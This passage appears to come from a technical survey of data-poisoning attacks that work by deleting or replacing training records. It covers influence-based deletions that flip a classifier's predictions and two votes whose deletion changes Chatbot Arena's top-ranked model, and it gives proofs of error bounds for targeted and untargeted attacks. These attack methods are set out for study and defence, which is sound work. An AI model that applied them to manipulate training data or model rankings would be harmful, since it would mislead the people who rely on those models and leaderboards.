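| Joy or sadness | 9,025 | 95 | 345 | 327 | 91% | 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 98 | 415 | 239 | 60% | 44% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 134 | 177 | 569 | 91% | 68% |

All ten averages exceed √m, but none is more than 4.4% of the training set. The search had no cap on k, so the shares of flipped predictions are not comparable with Barash and colleagues' success rates. The number of deletions needed varied widely between test cases. Many needed only a few dozen, and some needed only one. For example, the model had classified one favourable film review as negative, and deleting a single superficially similar negative review would have corrected the prediction.

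That example also shows that these counts do not measure adversarial risk, because Yang and colleagues counted every change of prediction, including changes from wrong to right. They measured what Hanneke and colleagues call prediction instability, without fixing a deletion budget.

Despite the low figures for the essays, the other predictions may still be vulnerable to deletion. Only the top 10% of essays had the label "A". Deleting all the others would leave a model trained only on A's, which would presumably give almost any essay an A. This would take about 10,500 deletions, so it is hardly a practical attack, but it shows that the search can fail even when a suitable set exists. A failed search therefore does not prove that a prediction is robust. A successful search does prove that the prediction is fragile, though it may miss a smaller set.

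The results also don't support the idea that more accurate models are more vulnerable. BERT features gave higher accuracy than word counts on four of the five datasets and equal accuracy on the essays, but a smaller share of predictions flipped with BERT on all five. The comparison is imperfect because the influence estimates were also less reliable with BERT. On the tweets, the search returned a set for 90% of test cases, but only 68% flipped after retraining. Still, the comparison involves deletion, unlike Gao and colleagues' experiments on neural networks.

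A model's confidence in a prediction does not reliably indicate how many training examples must be deleted to overturn it. Yang and colleagues found that confident predictions tended to need more deletions, but that deleting a small set would still overturn many of them. The refined search found these sets quickly, taking between about 0.2 and 2.2 seconds per test case on a desktop processor.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with random deletion. On the film reviews, they deleted between 50 and 3,000 examples and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. Deleting examples chosen by influence moved them more than deleting random examples or those most similar to the test case. This suggests that an attacker who knows the model can do better than deleting near neighbours. However, the similarity scores ignored the labels, and the effects of deleting neighbours from both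 classes partly cancel out, so this is not a direct test of Barash and colleagues' version of neighbour deletion.

All of this concerns logistic regression, whose training loss has a single minimum. A neural network's parameters may vary with the random seed used in training, and so may the set of decisive examples. For such models, Yang and colleagues point to datamodelling, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published in 2022. This method retrains the network on many random subsets of the data and fits a second model that predicts the network's output from the subset used. The repeated training requires a lot of computation.

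### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to rankings of language models in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer, and asked how many votes would have to be deleted to change the top-ranked model. They refitted only the ranking and did not retrain any language model, so their results don't show how deleting examples from a chatbot's training data would affect its behaviour.

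The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a score θ_i and assumes that it beats chatbot j with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

The scores are those that make the recorded votes most likely. This is a form of logistic regression, so it is again easy to estimate each vote's influence on the gap between two scores. Huang and colleagues deleted the votes with the largest estimated influence and then recalculated the scores exactly, so every reversal they report is real, but they may have missed others.

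Deleting two of the 57,477 votes, or 0.0035%, changed which chatbot ranked first. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, an older version of GPT-4, had lost to the chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Without these losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which version originally ranked first, but deleting a chatbot's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-1106-preview must have been second.

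Such a small number reflects how close the two scores were more than the size of the file. A lead that depends on two votes is well within the sampling error. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were generally more sensitive to deletions where the scores were closer. Chatbot Arena's operators also publish a ranking that takes statistical uncertainty into account, but in some of the rankings that Huang and colleagues examined, a chatbot that was the sole leader by this method still lost that status after a small number of deletions.

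The most robust ranking in the audit was MT-bench, in which experts judged six chatbots on 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its leader took 92 deletions out of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to the quality of the questions and the judges, though a larger gap at the top would have the same effect. They also tested other chatbot rankings and two from sport. In professional basketball, deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. A cap of √m deletions would have allowed every reversal they found except the one in the expert-judged version of MT-bench, where it permits only 57.

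## Deleting examples to raise the average error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* that an attacker can cause errors in any learner by deleting examples. Their attacker removes the only records that could show which of two rules is true, so no learning algorithm can tell them apart. By deleting 1% of the records, such an attacker can force an average error of nearly half a percentage point. If the learner uses empirical risk minimization, deleting 1% of the records adds at most one percentage point to the guaranteed error, whatever the attacker knows.

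### Emptying the region where two rules disagree

Take two rules c₁ and c₂ in H that give different answers only in a region of mass λ, and suppose that one of them is true, so OPT is zero. The attacker deletes every record in the region. All remaining records have the same label under c₁ as under c₂, so the learner receives the same kind of file in both cases. Whatever rule ĥ it returns, each point in the region gets the wrong answer under one of the two truths. The two errors therefore add up to at least λ:

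P[ĥ(x) ≠ c₁(x)] + P[ĥ(x) ≠ c₂(x)] ≥ λ

The learner's average error is then λ/2 or more under at least one of the possible true rules. The attacker does not need to know which rule is true or read the labels.

Suppose m is 10,000 and k is 100. A region with λ = 0.8% contains 80 records on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the attacker can delete them all in about 99 files out of 100. The forced error is about 0.4%. The proof by Diochnos and colleagues compares only the expected number of records with the budget k, so it doesn't account for this variation.

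In the bank example, c₁ might approve incomes of 30,000 or more and c₂ incomes of 30,200 or more, with 0.8% of customers in between. After the deletions, the file contains nobody in that band. A threshold that splits these customers in half misjudges 0.4% of all customers whichever rule is correct, so this pair of rules can't be used to prove a lower bound above 0.4% on the average error. With the full file, the bank could set a threshold that misjudges at most about 0.01% of customers.

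If all members of the group report the same income, the bank must approve or refuse them all, so it misjudges either 0.8% of customers or none. Under one of the two truths, it makes the 0.8% error in about half of all files. A PAC guarantee must hold with probability 1 − δ for every δ, however small. So no learner that returns a rule with one fixed answer for each description can guarantee an error below 0.8% here.

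### Which classes are exposed

The attack needs two rules that disagree on a region of about the right size, and many familiar classes contain such pairs. Suppose a bank approves customers who meet every condition on a list, and half of all customers meet each condition, independently of the others. A rule with six conditions and the same rule with a seventh added disagree on 1/128 of customers, or 0.78%. If a half-plane's boundary passes through the centre of a rotationally symmetric distribution, rotating the boundary about the centre can give a disagreement region of any desired size.

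In the half-plane example, every possible truth has a slightly rotated partner. Diochnos and colleagues show that the learner then fails on at least half of all truths, so the vulnerability is not limited to a few contrived ones.

An agnostic guarantee covers every distribution, so one bad distribution is enough to break it. If H contains two rules that agree at one point and disagree at another, we can choose a distribution that puts 0.8% of the mass on the point where they disagree and the rest on the point where they agree. Thresholds, with d = 1, already contain such rules, so the attack depends very little on the VC dimension. It does not work on a class of two rules that disagree everywhere, because one surviving record would be enough to identify the true rule.

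Collecting more data does not help if η stays the same. With a million records and 10,000 deletions, the attacker can delete every record from a region of probability 0.97% in more than 99 files out of 100, which forces an average error of about 0.49%. The larger file helps the attacker slightly, because the number of records in the region varies less relative to the budget. If the number of deletions k is instead fixed at 100, the forced error in a file of that size falls to 0.004%.

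### A ceiling for empirical risk minimization

An elementary derivation limits the damage. Let S be the full file, R the set of deleted records, ĥ the rule with the fewest errors on the survivors and h* the best rule in H. Write E_S(h) for the number of errors that h makes on S, and E_S∖R(h) for the number it makes on the survivors. Then

E_S(ĥ) ≤ E_S∖R(ĥ) + |R| ≤ E_S∖R(h*) + |R| ≤ E_S(h*) + |R|

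The first step allows for the worst case, in which ĥ misjudges every deleted record. The middle step holds because ĥ has the fewest errors on the survivors, and the last because putting records back can't reduce the errors of h*. Since |R| is at most k, dividing by m shows that the training error of ĥ on the full file exceeds that of h* by at most η. If the training error and the true error of every rule in H differ by at most g, it follows that

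L_D(ĥ) ≤ OPT + η + 2g

Without an attack, the bound is OPT + 2g, so deleting 100 of 10,000 records adds at most one percentage point to it.

The gap g is defined for the full file, which is an independent sample even though the learner never sees all of it. The bound therefore holds for every set of k deletions at once, including one chosen by an attacker who has read the whole file and knows D. The earlier attack on the income threshold comes very close to this limit, since it raised the error by two percentage points with an η of 2.01%.

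The sampling error determines whether anyone could notice such an increase. In the general agnostic case, the sampling error is roughly √(d/m), so η exceeds it only when m is greater than d/η². For η = 1%, this requires more than 10,000 records for thresholds and 30,000 for half-planes. In the realizable case, the sampling error falls much faster, roughly as d/m, so a 1% attack on a threshold can exceed it with only a few hundred records.

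### An agnostic learner with no such ceiling

The derivation depends on how empirical risk minimization picks its rule, and the agnostic guarantee alone would not be enough. A bank could run empirical risk minimization but refuse everyone if its file opens with 20 defaults followed by 20 repayments. Independent draws from any distribution produce this opening with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. If the required pattern lengthens slowly as the file grows, this probability eventually falls below any δ, so the bank's method is an agnostic PAC learner.

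A sample-aware attacker can create the opening by deleting examples. If half of the borrowers defaulted, the attacker goes through the file from the start, deletes repayments until the file begins with 20 defaults in a row, and then deletes defaults until 20 repayments follow. This takes about 40 deletions. The bank then refuses everyone and misjudges half of its customers, although η is only 0.4%.

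This learner is contrived, but it meets the definition, so an agnostic PAC guarantee gives no useful bound on the average error under sample-aware deletion. The upper bound from the 2021 theorem covers every agnostic PAC learner, but only if the attacker chooses the region to clear before the sample is drawn. This bank could protect itself by shuffling its file before training, which would destroy the attacker's ordering.

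### Deleting without seeing the file

*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* compares deletion by attackers with and without access to the sample. The learner must find a half-plane whose boundary passes through the centre of a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. With a deletion budget of η = 1%, the sample-aware attacker tilts the true boundary by 0.9 degrees and deletes every record between the original and tilted lines. That region holds 0.5% of the distribution, or about 50 of 10,000 records, which is well within the budget. The forced error is proportional to η, as in the attack by Diochnos and colleagues, which the paper acknowledges as its model.

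The oblivious attacker chooses which records to delete by their position in the file, such as records 17, 204 and 3,981, without knowing what they contain. The remaining records are still independent draws from D, so the only effect is a smaller sample. Deleting 100 of 10,000 records might raise the error from 0.0100% to 0.0101%.

The proof sketch supports only a bound of order 1/((1 − η)m) on the error under oblivious deletion, whereas the theorem gives a bound that is exponentially small in the number of surviving examples. The exponential bound can't be right for this problem, because a learner has an average error of order 1/m even when no examples are deleted. The separation still holds with the weaker bound, since the error under oblivious deletion goes to zero as the file grows, while the sample-aware attacker keeps it at order η.

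Adding records blindly may do more harm than deleting them blindly, because a deletion puts nothing misleading into the data. For the same half-planes, the paper bounds the damage from blindly added records at order η², or about 0.01% for η = 1%. A forged record can mislead the learner only if the true boundary passes near it, and a forger who doesn't know the boundary can place records near only a small share of the possible boundaries.

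Oblivious deletion looks almost harmless in these results only because they define "oblivious" narrowly. The oblivious attacker of Blanc and Valiant also commits in advance, but may choose a filter that depends on what a record contains. For example, a filter that discards every borrower with an income between 30,000 and 30,200 carries out the whole disagreement-region attack without anyone looking at the file. The filter is even stronger in one respect, because it may remove a region of mass exactly η, while an attacker with a fixed number of deletions needs a margin for files that happen to contain too many records from the region. The average error depends mainly on whether the attacker can select records by their contents. Seeing the particular sample adds little against empirical risk minimization, because the ceiling of η + 2g also applies to an attacker who sees it.

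### When seeing the sample adds nothing

For other learners, seeing the sample can matter a great deal. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, give a coin-flip example that carries over to the bank. Suppose half of all borrowers default, the file has 10,000 records, and the bank approves every applicant if the number of defaults on file is a multiple of 100. A filter fixed in advance can barely change the chance of such a count, which stays close to 1%. An attacker who can count the defaults can guarantee it by deleting at most 99 of them.

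Blanc and colleagues proved that one large family of learners does not have this weakness. A statistical query learner queries only averages over the file, such as the share of borrowers who earn less than 30,000 and defaulted, and it must work even if the answers are slightly off. If such a learner withstands oblivious attackers, it also withstands sample-aware ones unmodified. They also proved that the two kinds of attacker are equivalent for every kind of learner when the adversary adds records, provided that the learner first draws a random subsample from a larger file. They identified deletion as an important open case.

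Blanc and Valiant's theorem, described earlier, settled the question, again with random subsampling. The example of the bank that counts its defaults shows why subsampling helps. If the bank draws 10,000 records at random from a much larger file, chance determines the exact number of defaults among them. The attacker can still shift the proportion of defaults in the large file, but a filter could do that too.

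The proof has to deal with attacks that no single filter can imitate. Suppose half of all borrowers default and η is 50%. A sample-aware attacker can delete whichever label is rarer in the file, leaving only defaults or only repayments, each about half the time. A filter produces independent records, so no filter yields files that are always uniform but vary in which label they contain. A coin toss between two filters, however, reproduces the attack exactly. (Blanc and Valiant give this example with altered records, but it works equally well with deletion.)

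Training on a random subsample of a larger file always lets a learner that withstands every oblivious attack withstand sample-aware attacks too, up to a small error. After the subsampling, any sample-aware attack acts like a random choice among oblivious ones, which can't do more damage on average than the most damaging of them. A central step in the proof is to fix the values of a few records, after which small random groups of the others behave almost independently. The size of the larger file depends on the subsample size and on η, and it grows as η approaches one because few records then survive.

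Subsampling also protects LASSO, a regression method that selects relevant features, in the main theorem of *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, which concerns added records. An attacker who sees the sample can find a feature that LASSO nearly selects by chance and add records that make LASSO select it, while an attacker who can't see the data has to guess which feature that is. Blanc and colleagues point out that LASSO would select the correct features even against the sample-aware attacker if it ran on a random subsample.

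### Malicious and nasty noise

Two older models let the adversary put false records into the file. In malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant defined in 1985 and Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed in 1993, records arrive one after another. The adversary replaces each with probability η, so chance decides which genuine records are lost. It can supply any record it likes, knowing the earlier records but not the later ones. In nasty noise, which Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary reads the whole file and chooses which fraction η of the records to replace.

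The two-rule construction allows all three operations to be compared on the same scale. Suppose all disputed customers have the same income and η is 1%. The attacker can delete examples to hide the truth about a group making up almost 1% of customers, and the bank may misjudge all of them.

The malicious adversary can't remove the group's genuine records, but it can add an equal number of false ones, so that the file looks the same whichever of the two truths holds. Genuine records from a group of mass λ make up (1 − η)λ of the file and false ones make up η, so the two shares are equal when λ = η/(1 − η), which is 1.01% for η = 1%. The nasty adversary can reverse the labels of half the records in a group of 2%, so the bank risks an error of 2%.

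The η term in the upper bound for empirical risk minimization also doubles when the adversary can replace records. Deleting k records favours ĥ over h* by at most k errors. Replacing a record can both remove an error that ĥ made and add one to h*, so k replacements can favour ĥ by up to 2k errors, and the bound becomes OPT + 2η + 2g. At the same η, nasty noise can do about twice as much damage as deletion, while malicious noise does roughly as much as deletion.

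The agnostic guarantee covers one kind of label change. Suppose some rule in H labels every example correctly, and an attacker changes the labels of a fixed share η of the population before the sample is drawn. That rule has an error of η on the altered distribution, so an agnostic learner's error is at most η + ε there and at most 2η + ε on the original distribution. Blanc and Valiant note that agnostic learning usually refers to this oblivious kind of label change, and their theorem shows that it is equivalent to the sample-aware kind up to a polynomial increase in sample size.

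Diochnos and colleagues contrast their attack with older results, in which the adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the data. Their adversary adds nothing false and removes only an inverse-polynomial fraction, such as 1/n¹⁰ for data with n features. Deleting so few examples forces only a tiny average error, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds for this kind of error. The deletions do so much damage in their paper because another attack follows them.

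### Deletion followed by altered test cases

In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the test case but not the training file. In the hybrid attack of Diochnos and colleagues, the adversary also deletes the training records in the disagreement region before training. It then changes each test input x into a nearby input x̃, and succeeds if the learned rule is wrong about x̃. For some ground truth, with probability about one half over the training file, the adversary succeeds on at least 99% of test inputs. No amount of training data prevents this, as long as the adversary can delete the same small fraction.

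The theorem requires that for every size down to an exponentially small one, H contains a pair of rules that disagree on a region of that size, to within a constant factor. It also requires the inputs to be concentrated, which means that in high dimensions any region with a modest share of the probability lies close to almost every other point. Gaussian inputs are concentrated, and so are inputs made up of many independent features if distance is the number of features that differ.

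Suppose a bank records n = 10,000 independent yes-or-no facts about each borrower, each of them true for half of all customers. If the learned rule has an error of α, a standard concentration inequality shows that an adversary can turn all but a share β of customers into misjudged ones by changing at most

√(n/2) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))

facts per customer. With α = 0.4%, the error forced by the deletions in the earlier example, and β = 1%, this is 318 facts, or about 3% of the total. If the deletions force an error of only 0.004%, it is 377 facts. An initial error a hundred times smaller thus costs the adversary only 59 more changes.

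The changes to the test cases therefore cause nearly all of the amplification. Deletion only keeps the initial error from vanishing, since if the rule made no errors, the adversary could not change a customer into one that the rule misclassifies. Without deletion, a learner could make its error low enough to be safe, but Diochnos and colleagues show that it would need more than polynomially many examples in n, and exponentially many if the adversary may make somewhat larger changes. The hybrid attack makes on the order of √(n ln(1/λ)) changes, although the theorem as stated omits the logarithm.

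How alarming this is depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose the bank has learned a rule with six conditions, but the true rule has a seventh. An adversary can cause the bank to misjudge any customer by changing at most seven facts in the application, so that it meets the first six conditions and fails the last. But those facts determine who repays, so the altered application describes a different borrower, whom the bank would have misjudged anyway. The bank's error on unaltered applications is still 0.78%.

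Under another common definition, the adversary succeeds only if the decision on x̃ is wrong for the original customer x. The two definitions coincide if small changes never affect the true label, which is usually true of images and speech. Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold under this other definition when the two differ. Their proofs cover mathematically convenient distributions and don't show that real images or recordings are concentrated enough for the theorem to apply.

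## Deleting examples to get one test case wrong

If a bank uses empirical risk minimization, deleting 1% of its records adds at most one percentage point to the guaranteed average error. That ceiling is little comfort to a particular applicant, because it does not limit the targeted error, the probability that some permitted set of deletions makes the learner wrong on a random test case. If the learner makes random choices of its own, the attacker picks the deletions that make a mistake most likely, and the targeted error becomes

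E[max over S′ of P[A(S′)(x) ≠ y]]

The expectation averages over the file S and the test case (x, y), and the inner probability comes from the learner's random choices.

### Ten rare trades

Suppose 95% of a bank's customers have ordinary jobs and always repay. The other 5% belong to ten rare trades, each with 0.5% of the customers. Within each trade, either everyone repays or everyone defaults, but one trade's behaviour doesn't help predict another's. H contains all 1,024 ways of approving or refusing the ten trades, so d is 10 and OPT is zero.

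A file of 10,000 records holds about 50 from each trade, so the bank normally learns all ten answers. Suppose an attacker can delete up to 100 records. When a beekeeper applies, the attacker deletes every beekeeper's record, which almost never takes more than 100 deletions. The bank then has to guess, and if both answers were equally plausible beforehand, it is wrong half the time, whatever its method. The same attack works on all ten trades, which together make up 5% of applicants, so the targeted error is 2.5%.

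An attacker who must choose one set of deletions for all applicants can delete all the examples from only two of the ten trades. The bank then guesses for about 1% of its customers and has an average error of about 0.5%. In general, if d groups each have a mass just under η, targeted deletion can force an error of nearly dη/2, while untargeted deletion can force only about η/2. The targeted error therefore scales with the richness of H, which hardly affects the average error.

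Hanneke and colleagues proved that the smallest targeted error a learner can guarantee in the realizable case is of order dη. It is at most 42dη and at least the smaller of dη/32 and 1%. Their theorem covers every class in which two rules agree at one point and disagree at another, and every file of at least 1/η records. They leave the large gap between the constants as an open problem. For the ten trades, 42dη is 420%, so the upper bound is uninformative.

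The adversary in this theorem replaces training examples, but the lower bound also holds for an adversary that deletes them. In the proof, the adversary changes the label on every copy of the target. Deleting those copies works just as well, because the rest of the training set is unrelated to the target's label.

The upper bound also carries over to deletion. Gao and colleagues consider replacement essentially as powerful as removal and addition together, except that it preserves the size of the file. The bank can restore the size with dummy records if it knows how many loans it made. It must also shuffle the padded file if the learner splits it into blocks by position, because deleting the first record moves every later record up one place and may change every block. The guarantee then holds on average over the shuffles.

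### Empirical risk minimization and the longest gap

The rate dη describes the best possible learner, and an ordinary agnostic PAC learner may do far worse. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with intervals that can be adapted to deletion. Suppose H contains every rule of the form "approve incomes between a and b", incomes are uniform over some range, and every borrower defaults. Any interval that contains no recorded income then makes no training errors, so empirical risk minimization can choose any of them. One version picks the shortest, which is empty, and refuses everyone. Another picks the longest, which in a file of 10,000 records is a gap between neighbouring incomes containing about 0.1% of customers, and the bank wrongly approves only those.

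To get a particular applicant approved, an attacker deletes the 100 records with incomes closest to the applicant's. This opens a gap containing about 1% of customers, roughly ten times the longest natural gap. The bank approves everyone in the gap. The attack works for practically every applicant, so the targeted error is close to 100%, although the average error after any one attack is only about 1%.

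This learner has the full agnostic guarantee, because every version of empirical risk minimization for intervals does. The guarantee therefore gives no useful bound on the targeted error under deletion, even for a learner whose average error stays low. The version that picks the shortest interval is much harder to attack. Deletions can only trim the learned interval at its two ends, whatever the true interval is, so with η = 1% the targeted error is at most about 2%, plus a small sampling error.

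### Adding true records instead of deleting them

Blum and colleagues' attacker only adds correctly labelled records, which makes this a "clean-label" attack. To get the applicant approved, the attacker adds defaults to every gap longer than hers until hers is the longest. For a typical applicant, this takes well over a thousand additions, whereas a few dozen deletions would be enough.

But in the worst case over classes, deleting examples and adding them are about equally strong attacks at the same budget. Blum and colleagues show that if the attacker may add at most k examples, about dk/ε examples are enough to keep the targeted error below ε, up to logarithmic factors, and that some classes need that many. With m examples, the error is therefore of order dk/m = dη, the same as for deletion.

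Deletion and addition differ when the attacker's budget is large. Unlimited deletion can leave the bank with no data, while unlimited addition leaves all the original data in place. In the example of the ten trades, empirical risk minimization still decides correctly after any number of true additions, because the 50 or so genuine beekeepers are enough to determine the decision.

Blum and colleagues found learners that resist unlimited additions for every class with d = 1 and every class closed under intersection, such as the rules that approve customers who meet all conditions on a list. For classes closed under intersection, the learner approves the smallest region that fits the data, and correctly labelled additions can only extend this region towards the correct one. For half-planes, no learner can guarantee a low targeted error against unlimited additions, however many records it starts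 with. A support vector machine may fail after a single added record unless the number of original records is exponential in the number of features.

*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) gives an extreme example of the damage deletion can do. It starts with a learning problem that no algorithm can solve and adds to each possible distribution a unique marker point that has a small probability. The problem becomes solvable because a copy of the marker in the training data identifies the distribution. An attacker who deletes every copy makes the problem unsolvable again.

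Blum and colleagues study only the realizable case, because it is unclear what a correct label is when borrowers with the same description have different outcomes. Deleting examples has a clear meaning even when outcomes differ in this way.

### A fair coin

Suppose all applicants look the same to the bank and half of them default. Each record's outcome is then like a fair coin toss, and H can consist of just two rules, approve everyone or refuse everyone. Both are wrong half the time, so OPT is 50%. Hanneke and colleagues use this coin problem to show how different the agnostic case is from the realizable one.

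A natural learner predicts whichever outcome is more common in the file. Among 10,000 records, the surplus of repayments over defaults has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. Let the attacker delete up to 200 records, so that η is 2%. If the applicant would repay, the attacker deletes repayments until defaults are in the majority. If the applicant would default, it deletes defaults instead. The attack fails only if the outcome being deleted starts with a surplus of at least about 200, which happens in about 2% of files. The bank is therefore wrong about this applicant about 98% of the time, although OPT is 50%. Its average error stays at 50%, because predicting repayment and predicting default are each wrong for half of all applicants. An attacker who can replace records needs only 100 replacements for the same effect, because turning a repayment into a default changes the surplus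 by two.

The attacker must know how this applicant's loan would turn out. In the realizable case the description determines the outcome, but here it does not, and a real attacker would rarely know it. If applicants with this description repay half the time, an attacker who knows only the description cannot raise the error above 50%. At other repayment rates, deleting a fraction η of the examples can change the majority only when the rate is within about η/2 of 50%, and the excess error is then at most about η, apart from sampling error. Majority prediction therefore fails this badly only against an attacker who knows the outcome, as the theory assumes.

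### Every deterministic learner has a tipping point

Other deterministic learners have the same weakness. Suppose a deterministic learner uses only the numbers of repayments and defaults, and the attacker deletes exactly 200 of the 10,000 records. If the remaining 9,800 are all defaults, the learner must predict default, or it would always be wrong in a population where everyone defaults. Likewise, it must predict repayment if they are all repayments. So for some number j, the learner predicts default when j of the remaining records are repayments and repayment when j + 1 are.

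Suppose full files drawn from a population contain about j + 100 repayments on average. By choosing how many of the 200 deletions are repayments, the attacker can leave either j or j + 1 of them, whichever produces the wrong prediction. This works if the number of repayments in the full file is within about 100 of its average. The standard deviation of that number is at most 50, so the attack succeeds in at least about 95% of files. It also works on learners that use the order of the records if the attacker may rearrange the file, as Gao and colleagues' definition of removal allows.

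Hanneke and colleagues proved the corresponding result for replacement. The probability that the learner predicts repayment from a clean file is a polynomial in p, the share of borrowers who repay, so it changes continuously from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1 and equals one half at some value q. When the repayment rate is q, a random clean file is equally likely to lead to either prediction. An inequality due to Talagrand then implies that the adversary can get either prediction from almost any such file by replacing about √(m ln m) of its m records. This is about 300 replacements for 10,000 records, or 3%, but only about 0.4% for a million records. At a fixed η, collecting more data therefore makes this attack easier.

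By the theorem, the adversary can force an error of at least about 2·OPT. The factor is two because the error is close to 100% and OPT is at most 50%. If a learner's tipping point is at a repayment rate of 30%, its error there is more than three times OPT.

Therefore, no deterministic learner can guarantee a targeted error of OPT plus a term that vanishes with η. Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner whose targeted error is at most C·OPT plus a term of order dη, where C is a constant whose best value they leave open. This guarantee is reasonable when the best rule is nearly perfect, but vacuous when the labels are fair coin flips, since OPT is then 1/2.

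Earlier work by Saeed Mahloujifar, Mohammad Mahmoody and others, which Blum and colleagues summarise, also gives the attacker a budget of order √m. If a learner has a non-negligible chance of misjudging a particular test case because of an unlucky training set, an attacker can make that mistake almost certain by replacing roughly √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones. The attack works only on test cases that the learner, deterministic or not, could already have misjudged without an attacker.

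### What randomness makes possible

A randomized learner can avoid a tipping point by approving with a probability that rises gradually with the share of repayments in the file. Deleting a few records then changes this probability only slightly, but the learner makes some unnecessary mistakes when nobody attacks. Bogdan Chornomaz, Yonatan Koren, Shay Moran and Tom Waknine found the best trade-off in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. If the adversary may replace a fraction η of the records, the smallest excess targeted error that a randomized learner can guarantee is of order

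√(dη)

up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound is √(dη)/36 for sufficiently large files, and the upper bound is 36√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)). As in the realizable case, the constants are far apart. The upper bound falls below 50% only when dη is less than about one in a million.

The rates dη and √(dη) are the ordinary sampling errors d/m and √(d/m) with 1/η in place of m. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner facing an attacker who controls 1% of the file can therefore guarantee only about as much as it could from 100 clean records, even if the file holds millions.

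The proof of the lower bound starts with one coin. Let η be 1%. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner approves after seeing a clean file from a population with repayment rate p. At a rate of 60%, approving is wrong 40% of the time and refusing is wrong 60% of the time, so the learner's excess error without an attack is 0.2·(1 − F(0.6)). If that excess error is at most five percentage points, F(0.6) must be at least 75%. By symmetry, F(0.4) must be at most 25%, so the probability of approval rises by at least 50 points as the repayment rate goes from 40% to 60%.

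If we divide this range into ten steps of two points each, F rises by five points or more in at least one step. If that step is from 46% to 48%, for example, the adversary chooses a population with a repayment rate of 47%. When the applicant would repay, the adversary alters about 1% of the records so that the file looks like a clean one from a population with a rate of 46%. When the applicant would default, it makes the file look like one from a population with a rate of 48%. The excess error is at least half of the rise in F, so at least 2.5 points.

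For a general η, the range extends √η on either side of one half and contains about 1/√η steps of length 2η. F must rise by about √η/2 in one of them, which gives an excess error of about √η/4. A learner could make F rise more slowly over a wider range, but it would then make too many mistakes when there is no attack.

The number of records the adversary has to alter varies from file to file, so the full proof allows for twice the expected number. This changes only the constant.

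### From one coin to d coins

The general case uses d kinds of applicant, each with its own repayment rate. Suppose a bank's customers are split equally among ten trades, and its file has a million records. An adversary who may replace 1,000 records controls 0.1% of the file. But if the applicant is a beekeeper, the adversary can replace only beekeepers' records and control 1% of the 100,000 that matter. In general, a fraction η of the whole file becomes a fraction dη of the records for the target's trade, and the bound for one coin becomes √(dη).

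This shortcut is incomplete because the adversary must choose all ten repayment rates before the file and the applicant are drawn. If it gave every trade the same rate, the learner could estimate that rate from the whole file, and the adversary controls only 0.1% of the file. More complicated patterns among the rates could also help the learner.

The proof closes the gap by drawing each trade's rate independently at random, so the other trades give no information about the target's rate. It therefore needs a distribution of rates that is hard for every learner, whereas in the argument for one coin the hard rate could depend on the learner. If the adversary can shift the rate by one percentage point, the following distribution and strategy work. With probability one half, the rate is 41% or 59%, each equally likely, and the adversary leaves the file unchanged. Otherwise the rate is one of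 42%, 44%, 46% and so on up to 58%, and the adversary shifts it by one point in the direction that misleads the learner.

A learner that hardly responds to the data does badly at 41% and 59%. A learner that does respond must raise its probability of approval somewhere between these two rates. The nine rates in between cover the whole range, so the adversary exploits every part of the rise. Any learner's excess error therefore averages at least 2.5 points over this distribution of rates.

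Because the recipe does not depend on the size of the file, it also gives a lower bound that holds on a single fixed distribution. Lower bounds in PAC theory usually choose a new hard distribution for each sample size m, so they don't rule out a learner whose error on any fixed distribution eventually goes to zero. A single coin has only eleven possible rates, and for every sufficiently large m, at least one of them forces a large excess error on the learner. Since there are infinitely many file sizes, some rate must do so for infinitely many of them. With d trades, the number of combinations is much larger but still finite, so the same argument applies. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* concludes that for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which an adversary can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes, though the learner may do better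 at other sizes.

### A sketch for deletion alone

The upper bound of order √(dη) also applies to deletion, by a padding and shuffling argument. No published theorem appears to give the lower bound for deletion alone, but the argument for replacement can be adapted. The proof below is only a sketch.

Suppose half of all borrowers repay, and an attacker deletes randomly chosen repayments that make up 1% of the file. The share of repayments falls from 50% to 49/99, or about 49.5%. If the attacker replaced those repayments with defaults instead, the share would fall to 49%. When the repayment rate is near 50%, deleting a fraction η of the file therefore shifts the rate by roughly η/2, about half as far as replacing the same fraction would.

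Deletion can still make neighboring populations look the same. If the repayment rate is 50%, deleting defaults that make up 1% of the file leaves a repayment share of 50/99. If the rate is 51%, deleting repayments that make up 1% of the file leaves the same share. Going from 40% to 60% now takes about twenty steps instead of ten. The probability of approval must rise by about 2.5 points in at least one of them, so the excess error is at least about 1.25 points, half as much as with replacement. The order is still √η. With d trades, the attacker uses all the deletions on the target's trade, and the order becomes √(dη).

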